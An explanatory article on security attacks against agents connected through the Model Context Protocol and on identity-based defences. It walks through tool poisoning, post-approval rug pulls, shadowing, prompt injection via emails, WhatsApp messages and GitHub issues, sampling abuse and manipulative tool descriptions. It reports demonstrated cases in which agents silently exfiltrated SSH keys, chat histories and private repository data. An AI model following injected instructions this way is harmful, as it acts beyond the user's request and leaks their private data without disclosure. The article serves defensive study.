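# Attacks through agents connected by the Model Context Protocol, and identity-based defences

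## How does an MCP connection work, and what does the agent trust?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that defines the format of the messages an AI application uses to discover and call outside tools and data sources. It is mainly used in agents, which are language models that a program runs in a loop so that they can look something up, act on what they find and go on to the next step without a person typing each one. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a tool, which is another program, to read a mailbox or change a file.

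David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers developed the protocol at Anthropic from the summer of 2024, and the company released it on November 25 of that year. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes the problem as the need for a custom connection to every new data source. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred services could require a thousand connectors, but with a shared standard each application and service implements the protocol once. Since December 2025 the project has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, and anyone may propose changes to the protocol.

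Use of MCP has grown very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's development kits (the libraries programmers use to build MCP software) in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but tool calls have risen too. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level in August 2026.

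AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a third-party tally, listed 78,140 MCP servers on December 5, 2026, nearly all from the official registry. It could measure installs for only 24,806 of them, and how many people use most of the rest isn't publicly known. Ten packages made up about 65% of the measured installs.

### One assistant, three servers

Suppose a user's assistant runs on her laptop and connects to three MCP servers. Her mail provider's server can search, read and send her mail. Her code host's server can read and write to her public and private repositories. The third server is a little-known currency converter by a developer she has never heard of, who offers it both as an installable package and as a hosted service. She asks the assistant to find the print shop's latest invoice, convert the total to euros and enter it in the accounts file of a private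 repository.

In MCP, the assistant application is called the host. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector that communicates only with that server, so this host runs three clients. The servers offer tools and data. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should not read the whole conversation or see into one another, and the host enforces the boundaries between them.

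That isolation does not extend to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, including instructions, tool descriptions and tool results. The host puts material from all three servers into this context because the model has to copy the invoice total from the mail server's result into a request to the converter. An adversary could try to use the same route to extract the contents of the mailbox.

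### A tool call from start to finish

Before the user's request reaches the model, each client sends its server a `tools/list` message. The server replies with an entry for every tool, containing a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host then places these entries in the context. Some hosts hold entries back until the model needs them, but in the simplest arrangement the context includes both the converter's description and the mail server's from the start, even if the user doesn't need the converter.

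Tools are "model-controlled", in the phrase of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter of the specification that governs them. The model decides from the conversation which tool to call and writes the arguments. In the example it might begin with a tool named `search_mail`. The host picks that choice out of the model's output and passes it to the mail server's client, which sends this request:

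```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_mail",
    "arguments": { "query": "print shop invoice" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "DeskAssistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
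  }
}
```

The format is JSON-RPC 2.0, an existing convention for asking another program to run a named procedure. The model supplied only the tool's name and the arguments; the client wrote everything else. The client uses the `id` to match the reply to the request. In earlier versions of MCP, the client and server began with a handshake and then kept a session going. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of July 28 dropped both, so every request now carries the protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it.

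The message does not identify the user. The `clientInfo` field names the software, but the client supplies that name itself, and under the Model Context Protocol schema servers should not rely on it for security decisions. To determine whose mail to search, a server must use a credential sent outside the JSON.

The mail server runs the search and returns a result, which is usually text but may also include images, audio, links or structured data. (A server can also request more information, such as a username, which the client obtains and includes when it repeats the call.) The host adds the result to the context, and the model reads it. The loop then repeats, first with a call to the converter and then with one to the code host.

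The specification recommends but does not require that hosts show users which tools the model has, display the arguments before sending them and ask for confirmation. A server cannot check what the host displayed. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, describe human approval at the host as the primary defence against harmful actions by agents, and often the only one. The July 2026 redesign came after their survey and left approval as a recommendation.

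### Local and remote servers

If the user installs the converter's package, it runs as a local server. The client launches it as a program on her laptop and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, a transport called stdio. If she chooses the hosted service, the converter is a remote server, and the client sends each message as an HTTP POST to one web address. The messages mean the same thing on either transport, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation.

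Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that stdio servers take credentials from the environment and that HTTP servers follow MCP's authorization framework. In practice, taking credentials from the environment tends to mean reading an environment variable or a settings file into which the user once pasted a key. The authorization framework is based on the login standard OAuth. The user logs in through a browser, and the client receives an access token, a credential that it sends with each request. Many implementations have no authentication at all, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

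A local server normally runs with the permissions of the user who launched it. Unless the host or the operating system confines it, the server can open any file the user can open, including the settings file that holds their other keys, without involving the model. A remote server cannot access the user's disk, but the user cannot inspect its code, and its operator can replace that code at any time without the user installing anything.

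### What the agent takes on trust

The model reads each tool's description before it calls any tool. Whoever runs the server writes that description, and the user may see only the tool's name. A server can also attach annotations, such as a flag marking a tool as read-only. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it leaves the host and the user to decide which servers to trust. A tool's name has to be unique only within its own server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. Server names need not be unique either, so the host must add its own labels to tell the tools apart.

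Trusting a server gives the agent little reason to trust the results it returns, because someone other than the server's operator often wrote them. Even if the user's mail provider is honest and competent, its server will deliver whatever a stranger wrote in an email, just as the code host will deliver whatever a member of the public wrote in a bug report.

A remote server also specifies where the user should log in. When a client connects without a valid token, the server directs it to a document that describes the server and names the service that issues tokens. The client therefore relies on the server for the login location at first contact, when it has the least information about that server.

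A server's list of tools may change after the user has approved the server. If the server supports change notices, it should send one to subscribed clients, but the protocol does not require the host to ask the user again. A server can also change what its tools do without changing the list. The NSA notes that approved servers can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without fresh consent. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a hostile change to a tool's definition or behaviour after the user has approved it.

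The list of things the agent trusts is still growing. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which servers deliver skills alongside their tools. A skill is a packaged set of written instructions for a kind of task, so the server is sending text that the model is supposed to follow.

### Instructions and data in one context

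Databases have had a similar weakness, which programmers can avoid by sending the query and its values through separate channels, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. MCP keeps descriptions, arguments and results in separate fields, but the host must combine them into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and the model computes its next output from the whole sequence. Hosts insert markers to show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give more weight to the user's part. But the markers are also tokens, and the model's learned tendency to follow them, even when strong, doesn't guarantee that an attack in a cleverly worded email will fail.

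MCP does not solve this problem. According to its documentation, the protocol covers only the exchange of context, not how applications manage what they receive. Gaire and colleagues observe that many implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation.

A host that stripped out anything that reads like an instruction would lose much of what makes MCP useful, because the protocol depends on models acting on what servers write. The specification advises a server that keeps shopping baskets to state in the tool's description when they expire, so that the model can plan around it. It also advises clients to pass error messages to the model so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. An error message stating that the departure date must be in the future is effectively an instruction, and a helpful one. It differs from an attack in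 whose purpose it serves, and no field in the message records that.

Output schemas can keep injected instructions out of some tool results. If the converter's schema allows only a number and the client enforces it, no sentence can get in through that field. This doesn't work for the body of an email, which has to be free text. *The Confused Deputy Returns* (2026), on the blog trackr.live, states that "every tool that returns text returns potential instructions."

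### Three attacks and the layer meant to stop them

In a prompt injection, an adversary puts instructions in text that a model receives as data, and the model follows them. This attack is older than MCP and works on any application that feeds outside text to a model. Three attacks on MCP-connected agents build on prompt injection or are related to it.

Context injection puts adversarial text into an agent's context through an MCP connection. A stranger can do it by emailing the user, and the converter's developer can do it by writing the text into a tool's description. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) puts people who write such text first among the adversaries it considers. When the text is in a tool's description or schema, the attack is called tool poisoning.

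Action redirection makes an agent use its legitimate tools for the adversary's purpose. The assistant in the example can already read private repositories and send mail, so an attacker who steers it needs no other powers. Credential harvesting means collecting the tokens, keys or secrets that an agent, its host or its servers hold. It may follow from the other two, as when injected text induces the model to reveal a key. It may also bypass the model, as when a malicious local program opens the settings file directly.

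Action redirection is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Every permission check passed because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory.

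An agent fits the description closely, and it is easier to confuse than a compiler, because any text it reads may do the job. A useful test comes from the trade publication SC Media, which advises companies to ask of each tool that changes something whether it verifies that the user requested the action, or only that the agent may call it. (The protocol's own guidance, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, applies the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, to an attack on servers that act as go-betweens in a login.)

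The main defence MCP specifies is an identity layer, which establishes who is calling (authentication), on whose behalf (delegation), and what the caller may do (authorization). For remote servers, this layer is based on OAuth, a standard that lets users allow an application to act on their account without giving it their password.

OAuth has four roles. The resource owner is the user, who owns the mail. The resource server, here the MCP server, holds the mail and answers requests for it. The client is the application that requests access, here the MCP client inside the assistant. The authorization server authenticates the user, records her consent and issues the access token. A token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail, and it has an audience, the one service that should accept it. The MCP security rules require a server to check that each token was issued for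 its own use. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In the example, the client attaches the mail token to every call it makes to the mail server, including any call the model made by following instructions in a stranger's email.

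## How does hostile text get into an agent's context?

To redirect an agent, an attacker must first get text into its context. MCP provides several routes, which differ in who writes the text, when the model reads it and how much of it the user sees.

| Route | Who writes the text | When the model reads it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions and schemas | The server's operator | In most hosts, before the user's task begins | Often only the tool's name |
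| Definitions changed after approval | The server's operator | After the host next fetches the tool list | Often nothing |
| Tool results | Anyone who can write where the tool reads, such as the sender of an email | During the task, after a call | Whatever the host shows of the result |
| Sampling (server requests for model output) | The server's operator | In the middle of a tool call | A review screen, if the host has one |
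| MCP Apps (interfaces supplied by the server) | The server's operator, through code in the interface | When the interface sends the text, or in a later turn | The interface, but not necessarily the text |

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examines the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. All eleven copy tool descriptions into the context unchanged. None checks for embedded instructions, web addresses or unusual length, and none compares successive tool lists. The researchers reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

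### Poisoned descriptions and schemas

The name "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), in which Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrated the attack with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's schema also had a text argument named `sidenote`. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer and pass their contents as the sidenote, on the pretext that the tool would otherwise fail. One was the settings file in which the AI code editor Cursor lists its MCP servers, typically along with their credentials. The other was the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other computers. The description also contained instructions to explain the mathematics of addition at length and not to mention the files.

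Cursor's agent complied. The attack needed both the tool's description, which contained the instruction, and its schema, which gave the agent an argument to put the stolen text in. Whatever the model writes as an argument goes to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name, and even the expanded view left out most of what the agent was about to send, including the key.

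Invariant Labs recommends that hosts show users the full description. That would help, but an attacker can still hide text from users who read it. Terminals obey ANSI escape codes, which are character sequences that set colours or move the cursor. According to *Model Context Protocol*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, attackers can use these codes to make part of a description invisible on the screen while the model still reads it.

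The Cursor demonstration dates from April 2025, and some newer models are much less likely to follow poisoned text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of 18 models in July 2026, the most resistant model almost never followed it, while the least resistant followed it about half the time.

### Harm without a call

In the addition example, the user called the malicious tool, but an attack can work without that call. The tool's description is in the context before the model calls anything, so it can change how the model uses other tools. Approval prompts don't help much, because they apply to calls and the poisoned tool is never called.

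Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) demonstrates an attack through the description of a tool that supposedly reports on the user's workstation. The description claimed that the user ran an obscure operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix was a command that let every account on the machine read and change the files in the user's home directory. The description also listed questions, such as how much disk space was left, for which the model should add the prefix without calling the tool. The clients that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix when they ran commands through other tools.

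A user could spot the prefix and refuse the command, but many code editors let users turn on automatic execution. People also tend to ask an assistant for help with things they don't know well, and someone who doesn't know the correct command is unlikely to notice the prefix.

The attacker can also delay the effect. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a poisoned tool description that does nothing until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then sends the attacker the whole conversation up to that point. A more selective trigger could be text that looks like an API key. Someone who tests the tool for a few minutes before approving it may never set off the trigger.

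### One hostile server and the calls to others

The currency converter in the earlier example can influence the model's calls to the mail server without being connected to it, because the converter's description is in the context when the model writes those calls.

In a test, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with an addition tool. The addition tool's description included a supposed technical rule that the email tool had to send all mail to one particular address for forwarding. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the email to the attacker's address instead. The agent did not tell the user about the change, which was visible only in the tool call's arguments. Invariant Labs calls this attack "shadowing". The mail server receives a request that looks like any other from the same client.

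A cruder method is to give the malicious tool the same name as a trusted one. Shaikh and Montaruli did this in 14 of their 45 attack scenarios. One framework, Pydantic AI, rejected the second tool with the same name, which ended the attack before the model read anything. This protection was a side effect of ordinary error checking, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing a different name.

Hosts that load descriptions only when the model needs them reduce the exposure, since a description outside the context cannot affect the model. Trail of Bits recommends that users disconnect servers they aren't using, which has a similar benefit.

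### Definitions that change after approval

All of this assumes that the hostile description was there when the user approved the server. A careful user might have read it and refused. In a rug pull, the attacker avoids that risk by waiting for approval and then changing the definition.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days after the first demonstration, shows how an attacker can change a tool's description after the user has installed it. The user's agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server, which could list her chats and send messages for her. She had also installed the attacker's server, which offered a single tool, `get_fact_of_the_day`. At first, the description said only that the tool returned a random fact. The second time the server started, it returned a different description for the same tool. Some clients showed users the original description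 but did not tell them that it had changed.

The new description was about WhatsApp. It instructed the agent to send all messages to a certain phone number, described as a proxy that would forward them to the real recipient. It also required each message to include the results of any earlier request for the chat list, supposedly so the proxy could verify the user's identity. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent her chat history to the attacker.

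The user still had to confirm the message, but the confirmation dialog was misleading. It showed a raw phone number, which is hard to check for someone who relies on a contact list. The message appeared to be just "Hi" because the stolen text came after a long run of spaces that the description had specified. The user would have had to scroll right to see it, and the dialog had no visible scrollbar.

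The agent never called `get_fact_of_the_day`, so the log of its actions showed only trusted tools. WhatsApp's encryption made no difference because the user had given the agent access to the messages. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox, which limits the files and programs it can reach, would not have helped either, because the server only returned a description. An attacker could also switch the description only briefly or only for certain users, which would make the attack hard to trace.

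The current protocol doesn't prevent this. Change notices are little use against a hostile server, which can choose not to send them. The specification also lets the tool list depend on a request's authorization, so that a server can leave out tools the user has no permission to call. As a result, a reviewer who inspects a hosted server from one account can't be sure that another account receives the same descriptions.

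### Results that carry other people's text

An attacker can get hostile text into an agent's context without running a server. Two days after publishing the WhatsApp attack, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer added a version in which the attacker needs only the victim's phone number. The attacker sends the victim a WhatsApp message containing the hostile text. When the agent later requests the list of chats from the trusted server, the result includes that message, which enters the model's context.

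The text from the first attack did not work until the researchers began the message with characters that imitated the end of a message record in the server's output, so that the rest appeared to be outside the message. Cursor's agent then leaked the user's contacts. The researchers compare this to early attacks on databases, in which the attacker also had to fit the text to its surroundings.

Invariant Labs found it somewhat harder to attack an agent through tool results than through a poisoned tool description. It suggests that developers may have trained models to give results less authority than descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context, but it did not test either explanation. An attacker who uses tool results does not have to persuade anyone to install anything. They only need to send the user an email, publish a web page that the agent might read, or comment on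 a public project. In a 2025 demonstration, an issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to disclose private data.

A hostile server can also put instructions in its own results. Errico and colleagues built a server with a harmless documentation tool and a tool for sending feedback. When an agent submitted feedback, the server returned a thank-you message with a claim that the company's IT settings required more information about the user's environment, and an instruction to collect it and send it in a second call. Several commercial agents did so. The feedback tool's description was also suspicious, because it included a request for logs and output from all the user's other servers. But a more careful attacker could leave the description clean and put the whole attack in the result.

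The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to sanitize their tool outputs. A hostile server will ignore this requirement, and an honest mail server can only partly meet it. The honest server can make sure that an email doesn't break the format of the result, which would have stopped the trick in the WhatsApp message, but it can't remove every request because ordinary mail is full of them. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) argues more generally that traditional input validation fails against such attacks because they exploit the model, not the application's logic.

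### Server requests for model output

Normally the client sends requests and the server answers. With sampling, the server sends a prompt to the client, which runs its own model on it and returns the output. A server that summarizes documents, for example, can use the user's model instead of paying for one.

A sampling request gives the server more control over the model's input than a tool description does. Under Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the server writes the messages and can propose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The server can also supply tools for the model to use while answering. Since July 2026, sampling requests have arrived inside the result of a tool call, and the client returns the model's output when it repeats the call.

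Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, tried three attacks on a coding assistant that supports sampling. The researchers wrote a server that summarized code but also added hidden text to the prompts it sent. In the first test, the hidden text asked for a fictional story as well as the summary. The model wrote about 1,000 additional words at the user's expense. The server received the full output, but the user saw only the summary because this assistant condensed the output before displaying it.

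The second test showed that the injected text could affect later requests. The hidden prompt made the model include an instruction in its answer, and the answer became part of the conversation. The assistant then answered the user's next questions in pirate language. In the third test, the hidden text led the model to call a tool that wrote a file to the user's disk. The assistant mentioned the file only in the middle of the summary, where a user was unlikely to notice it. Unit 42 cautions that other hosts may show more of the output or have other safeguards.

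The specification recommends letting users review and edit the prompt before the model runs, and see the output before it goes to the server, but whether they can depends on the host. With the protocol's official Ruby library, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a developer writes a function to handle sampling requests, and the client then answers them automatically. Unless that function asks the user first, nobody reviews the prompt.

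The July 2026 release deprecated sampling in favour of having servers call model providers directly. But Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months. Sampling will therefore remain in the specification until at least July 28, 2027, and hosts that support it remain exposed in the meantime.

### Interfaces supplied by the server

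MCP Apps is an optional extension that lets a server provide a small web page, such as a form or a chart, which the host displays inside the chat. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* lists Claude, GitHub Copilot in VS Code and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the hosts that support it.

The page runs in a sandboxed frame, which keeps it from reading the host's cookies or changing the page around it. It can still send text to the model, which is one of the extension's purposes. *SEP-1865*, the draft specification (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), defines two messages for this. With `ui/message`, the page adds a message to the conversation. With `ui/update-model-context`, it stores text that the host should give the model in later turns. The host may ask the user to consent to the added message and may display the stored text, but the draft requires neither.

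Unlike the other routes, `ui/message` adds text to the conversation with the role "user", and the host should preserve that role. A hostile page could therefore give its own text the extra weight that models learn to give the user's messages. This risk is theoretical, and a host can remove it by showing the user every such message before sending it. The draft's examples of possible attacks include sandbox escape, unauthorized tool calls and phishing, but not this one.

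The draft suggests that hosts review the page before the tool runs and record a hash of it, a kind of fingerprint, so that they can recognize an unwanted version. But a page may load scripts from outside sites that the server has declared. The hash doesn't cover those scripts, so whoever writes them can change what the page does without changing its hash.

### Pinning, signing and review

Several defences try to stop a tool's definition from changing without the user's approval. The simplest is pinning, technically called "trust on first use". The client stores the definition when the user first approves it and refuses any later version until the user approves that too.

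Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduces mcp-context-protector, a free tool that sits between the host and one server and passes messages in both directions, so neither needs any changes. When the user first adds a server, the tool blocks it completely, and the model does not receive even its descriptions. The user then reviews the server's general instructions and the descriptions of its tools and their parameters. The tool shows any ANSI escape codes as ordinary text. Once the user approves, the tool saves the whole configuration.

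If a tool's description or parameters later change, or a new tool appears, mcp-context-protector blocks only that tool. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the entire server. In the WhatsApp case, it would have blocked `get_fact_of_the_day` at the second launch, before the new description reached the model.

Pinning depends on the user's review, because the tool will preserve a poisoned description if the user approves it on the first day. Some servers also change often for good reasons, such as when the service behind them adds a feature. Trail of Bits concedes that users who see many harmless changes will start to miss the harmful ones or will turn the protection off. It advises organizations with such servers to have security engineers review changes centrally.

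The Extended Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in June 2025, requires providers to sign each version of a tool's definition with a cryptographic key. Any change requires a new version and a new approval. A client can then check who issued a definition as well as whether it has changed, so an impostor can't pass off a tool as the work of a known company. However, developers of both hosts and servers have to adopt the scheme and manage keys, whereas a wrapper works with existing software. A signature also doesn't make a description safe, since a malicious developer can sign a poisoned one.

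Registries could in theory review servers for everyone, but when Trail of Bits looked at them in July 2025, they had no standard process for reviewing code and no agreed list of attacks to look for. Even with better rules, a review at the time of listing wouldn't cover later changes, because the operator of a hosted server can change the tool descriptions without submitting anything new. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, argues for treating tool descriptions as code, with the same review, versioning, testing and monitoring. This is probably the most practical arrangement for an organization, since it can combine a central review with pinning and let its staff use only the versions that passed.

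### What a hash comparison catches

To pin a definition, a client can store a hash of it, as Invariant Labs recommends. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, and even a one-character change in the text produces a different string. Suppose the user approves the currency converter on Monday and its operator changes the description on Friday:

```diff
 {
   "name": "convert_currency",
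-  "description": "Converts an amount from one currency to another."
+  "description": "Converts an amount from one currency to another. [New instruction about who should receive outgoing mail]"
 }
```

The client hashes Friday's definition, finds that the hash doesn't match Monday's, and blocks the tool. The check is very reliable because the client doesn't have to interpret the new sentence, but for the same reason it would also block the tool over a corrected spelling mistake.

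Suppose that the converter never changes, but a stranger sends the user an email that looks like the print shop's invoice and contains the same instruction. The assistant calls `search_mail`. The definition of `search_mail` is identical to the one the user approved, so its hash matches and the call goes ahead. The hostile text arrives in the result. The client can't have an approved version of the result to compare it with, because a mailbox search is meant to find things the assistant hasn't read yet. A signature wouldn't help either, because the mail provider's server did deliver the email, so the signature would be valid.

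The same gap lets the converter's operator get around the check by leaving the definition alone and changing the code behind it so that the results start to include instructions.

mcp-context-protector can optionally scan results. The user connects a guardrail, a program that tries to recognize prompt injections, and mcp-context-protector holds back any result the guardrail flags until the user has looked at it. Unlike the hash comparison, the scan depends on a judgement about what the text means, so it can miss an attack or block a genuine invoice.

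## How does injected text turn an agent's actions against its user?

Hostile text in the context has no effect outside the conversation until the model writes a tool call. The call does not record which text prompted it, so a call prompted by a stranger's email looks the same as one prompted by the user. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that hosts run the tool the model names without independently checking the tool or its arguments. A host might try to call a tool that no longer existed because the model had seen its name earlier in the conversation.

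Injected text can change which tool the model calls, what arguments it passes, or when it makes the call. The email attack in the previous section changed one argument, the recipient. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) gives an example that changes the order of steps. A malicious tool's description persuades the model to call that tool after each of the others and pass it their outputs for a "security check". The agent may still complete the user's task, but the attacker receives a copy of each result. Injected text can also add steps the user never asked for, as in an attack on users of GitHub's MCP server.

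### The GitHub case, step by step

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed how a stranger could use a public bug report to extract a programmer's private data. Their demonstration, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), used a test account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game. The account's user had connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers, acting as the attacker, filed an issue (a bug report or comment) in the public repository. The issue contained instructions for any agent that read it.

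The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. The agent then opened a pull request there, a proposed change that other people can read and discuss. The pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

| What happened | Did the component behave correctly? |
|---|---|
| GitHub accepted an issue from a stranger. | Yes. Anyone may file an issue in a public repository. |
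| The MCP server returned the open issues, including the hostile one. | Yes. The agent had asked for them. |
| The model followed the issue's instructions and asked for data from the private repositories. | No. The user had asked only about public issues. |
| Claude Desktop passed on the model's calls. | Yes. By default it asks the user to confirm each call, but many users choose "Always Allow". |
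| GitHub returned the private data. | Yes. The request carried the user's authority, and users may read their own repositories. |
| The model wrote the private data into a pull request in the public repository. | No. Nothing in the user's request called for it. |
| GitHub published the pull request. | Yes. The user may open one there, and anyone may read it. |

As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent could reach the private data because it was working on the user's own account. Every request came from the user's client with a valid token, so GitHub accepted it and the attacker did not have to steal a credential. The attacker could then collect the data by opening a public web page. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the model in place of Hardy's compiler.

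Invariant Labs reported a successful demonstration but no success rate, and it was promoting its own scanner for such attacks. It argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching the server, because the weakness lay in the agent system as a whole. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls involving public repositories to keep access keys and other secrets from leaking (GitHub, 2025). The scan makes the attack harder, but it would not have caught this disclosure, because a salary doesn't look like an access key.

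In December 2025, GitHub added an optional lockdown mode that would have stopped this attack. According to GitHub's documentation, in public repositories the server then shows the agent only what people with push access (permission to change the code) have written. The agent can no longer read bug reports from outsiders, even if its user wants it to sort them. Lockdown mode also can't filter hostile text that arrives through another server. Invariant Labs' suggestions included limiting the agent to one repository per session, a kind of per-call policy discussed in a later section.

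### Three conditions for disclosure

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent can access private data.
- The agent reads text that an attacker can write.
- The agent can send information out.

The conditions apply only to disclosure. An attacker who wants to delete the user's files needs a route into the context and a tool that deletes files, but doesn't need a way to send anything out.

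GitHub's MCP server met all three conditions by itself, and so does the mail server in the earlier example, which can search a mailbox, return strangers' messages and send mail. Separate servers can also meet the conditions together. Suppose a user connects one server that fetches web pages, one that reads files on her laptop and one that posts to her company's chat. The first has no private data, the second has no connection to the internet, and the third posts only what it receives. A security reviewer who looked at each server separately might reasonably approve all three. But once they share a model, instructions in a web page can lead the model to read a file and post its contents in a channel that outsiders can see.

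Willison criticises MCP for encouraging people to mix tools in this way. When researchers find this kind of flaw in a single product, the vendor can usually block the route by which data leaves, but no vendor controls a combination of tools that the user has put together. These routes are also easy to overlook. Any tool that can load an image from a web address can leak data, because the address can contain the stolen text. A link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way.

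### How common the combinations are

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how many public servers could contribute to such an attack. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, used a language model to pick out tools whose descriptions suggested a relevant capability, and ran those tools to check what they did. They confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%), on 370 servers (27.2%), could supply at least one of the three conditions. They counted 128 servers that could bring in outside text, 155 that could read private data and 96 that could send data out. Only two servers could do all three, so an attacker would usually need to combine several.

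These figures are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers required hard-to-get accounts with outside services. They also describe the servers available, not the ones people install together, so they don't show how many users are exposed.

The researchers next built ten chains, each with one tool for each condition. Nine combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. In each trial, the user made an ordinary request, such as fetching a web page, and the returned content included the attacker's instructions. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten attempts, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent its contents through Gmail, worked eight times out of ten.

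The one chain that never worked required the model to read a web page, look up items on a work-planning board and publish them as the name of a folder in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks work better when the tools have some natural connection. This makes typical users more vulnerable, because they tend to connect tools that go together.

Under the researchers' assumptions, the attacker doesn't need to know which servers the victim has. This is plausible because the model can search its own list of tools for one that reads files or sends messages. But the result depends heavily on the model. When the researchers tried the web, file and Gmail chain with several models and hosts, it succeeded in 53 of 75 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0 of 75 against each of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers set the hosts to run tools automatically, so nobody could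 refuse a call.

### Colliding names

A server's operator can also redirect an agent by getting the model to choose the wrong tool. This is easier when tools share a name, which is common even among non-malicious servers. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a September 2025 survey of 1,470 servers, found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a prefix to each tool's name to distinguish between tools that share one.

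A host that neither adds prefixes to tool names nor rejects duplicate names can send a call to the wrong service. *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a user who had connected both GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, each of which offered a tool called `get_file_contents`. Calls meant for Obsidian went to GitHub. They failed because GitHub's tool required an argument that Obsidian's did not, and the failure made the mistake visible. An attacker would copy the original tool's arguments so that the call succeeded.

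Prefixes distinguish tools with identical names, but the model can still confuse similar names. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tested three hosts with a malicious tool whose name was nearly identical to a genuine one, and all three failed to tell them apart. A malicious tool's description can also mislead the model. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes tools that copy a legitimate tool's name and add a claim that the original is deprecated.

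### Descriptions written to win the model's preference

A malicious tool can get called without impersonating another tool if the model prefers it. In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made six servers that did the same job, such as reporting the weather or searching the web, compete for a model's calls. They repeated the test for eight kinds of server and five models. If the model had no preference, each server would receive about 17% of the calls. When the researchers added the sentence "This is the best tool in the world" to the start of one server's tool description, that server received all the calls in almost every setting.

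A human reviewer might notice such a crude boast, so the researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions as advertisements and repeatedly select the least suspicious versions. The share of calls these won ranged from 22% when GPT-4o chose the tool to 92% when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Descriptions that implied expert approval worked best, winning at least 95% of the calls on four of the five models. Language models asked to flag suspicious descriptions flagged 37.5% of those with the crude boast and 10% of the honest originals, but none of the refined expert-approval versions.

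The attack becomes less reliable when many servers use it. In a test with eight time servers, six of which had manipulative names or descriptions, three of the five models consistently chose one of the other two. Their stated reason was that it was the most straightforward tool. The test was small, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

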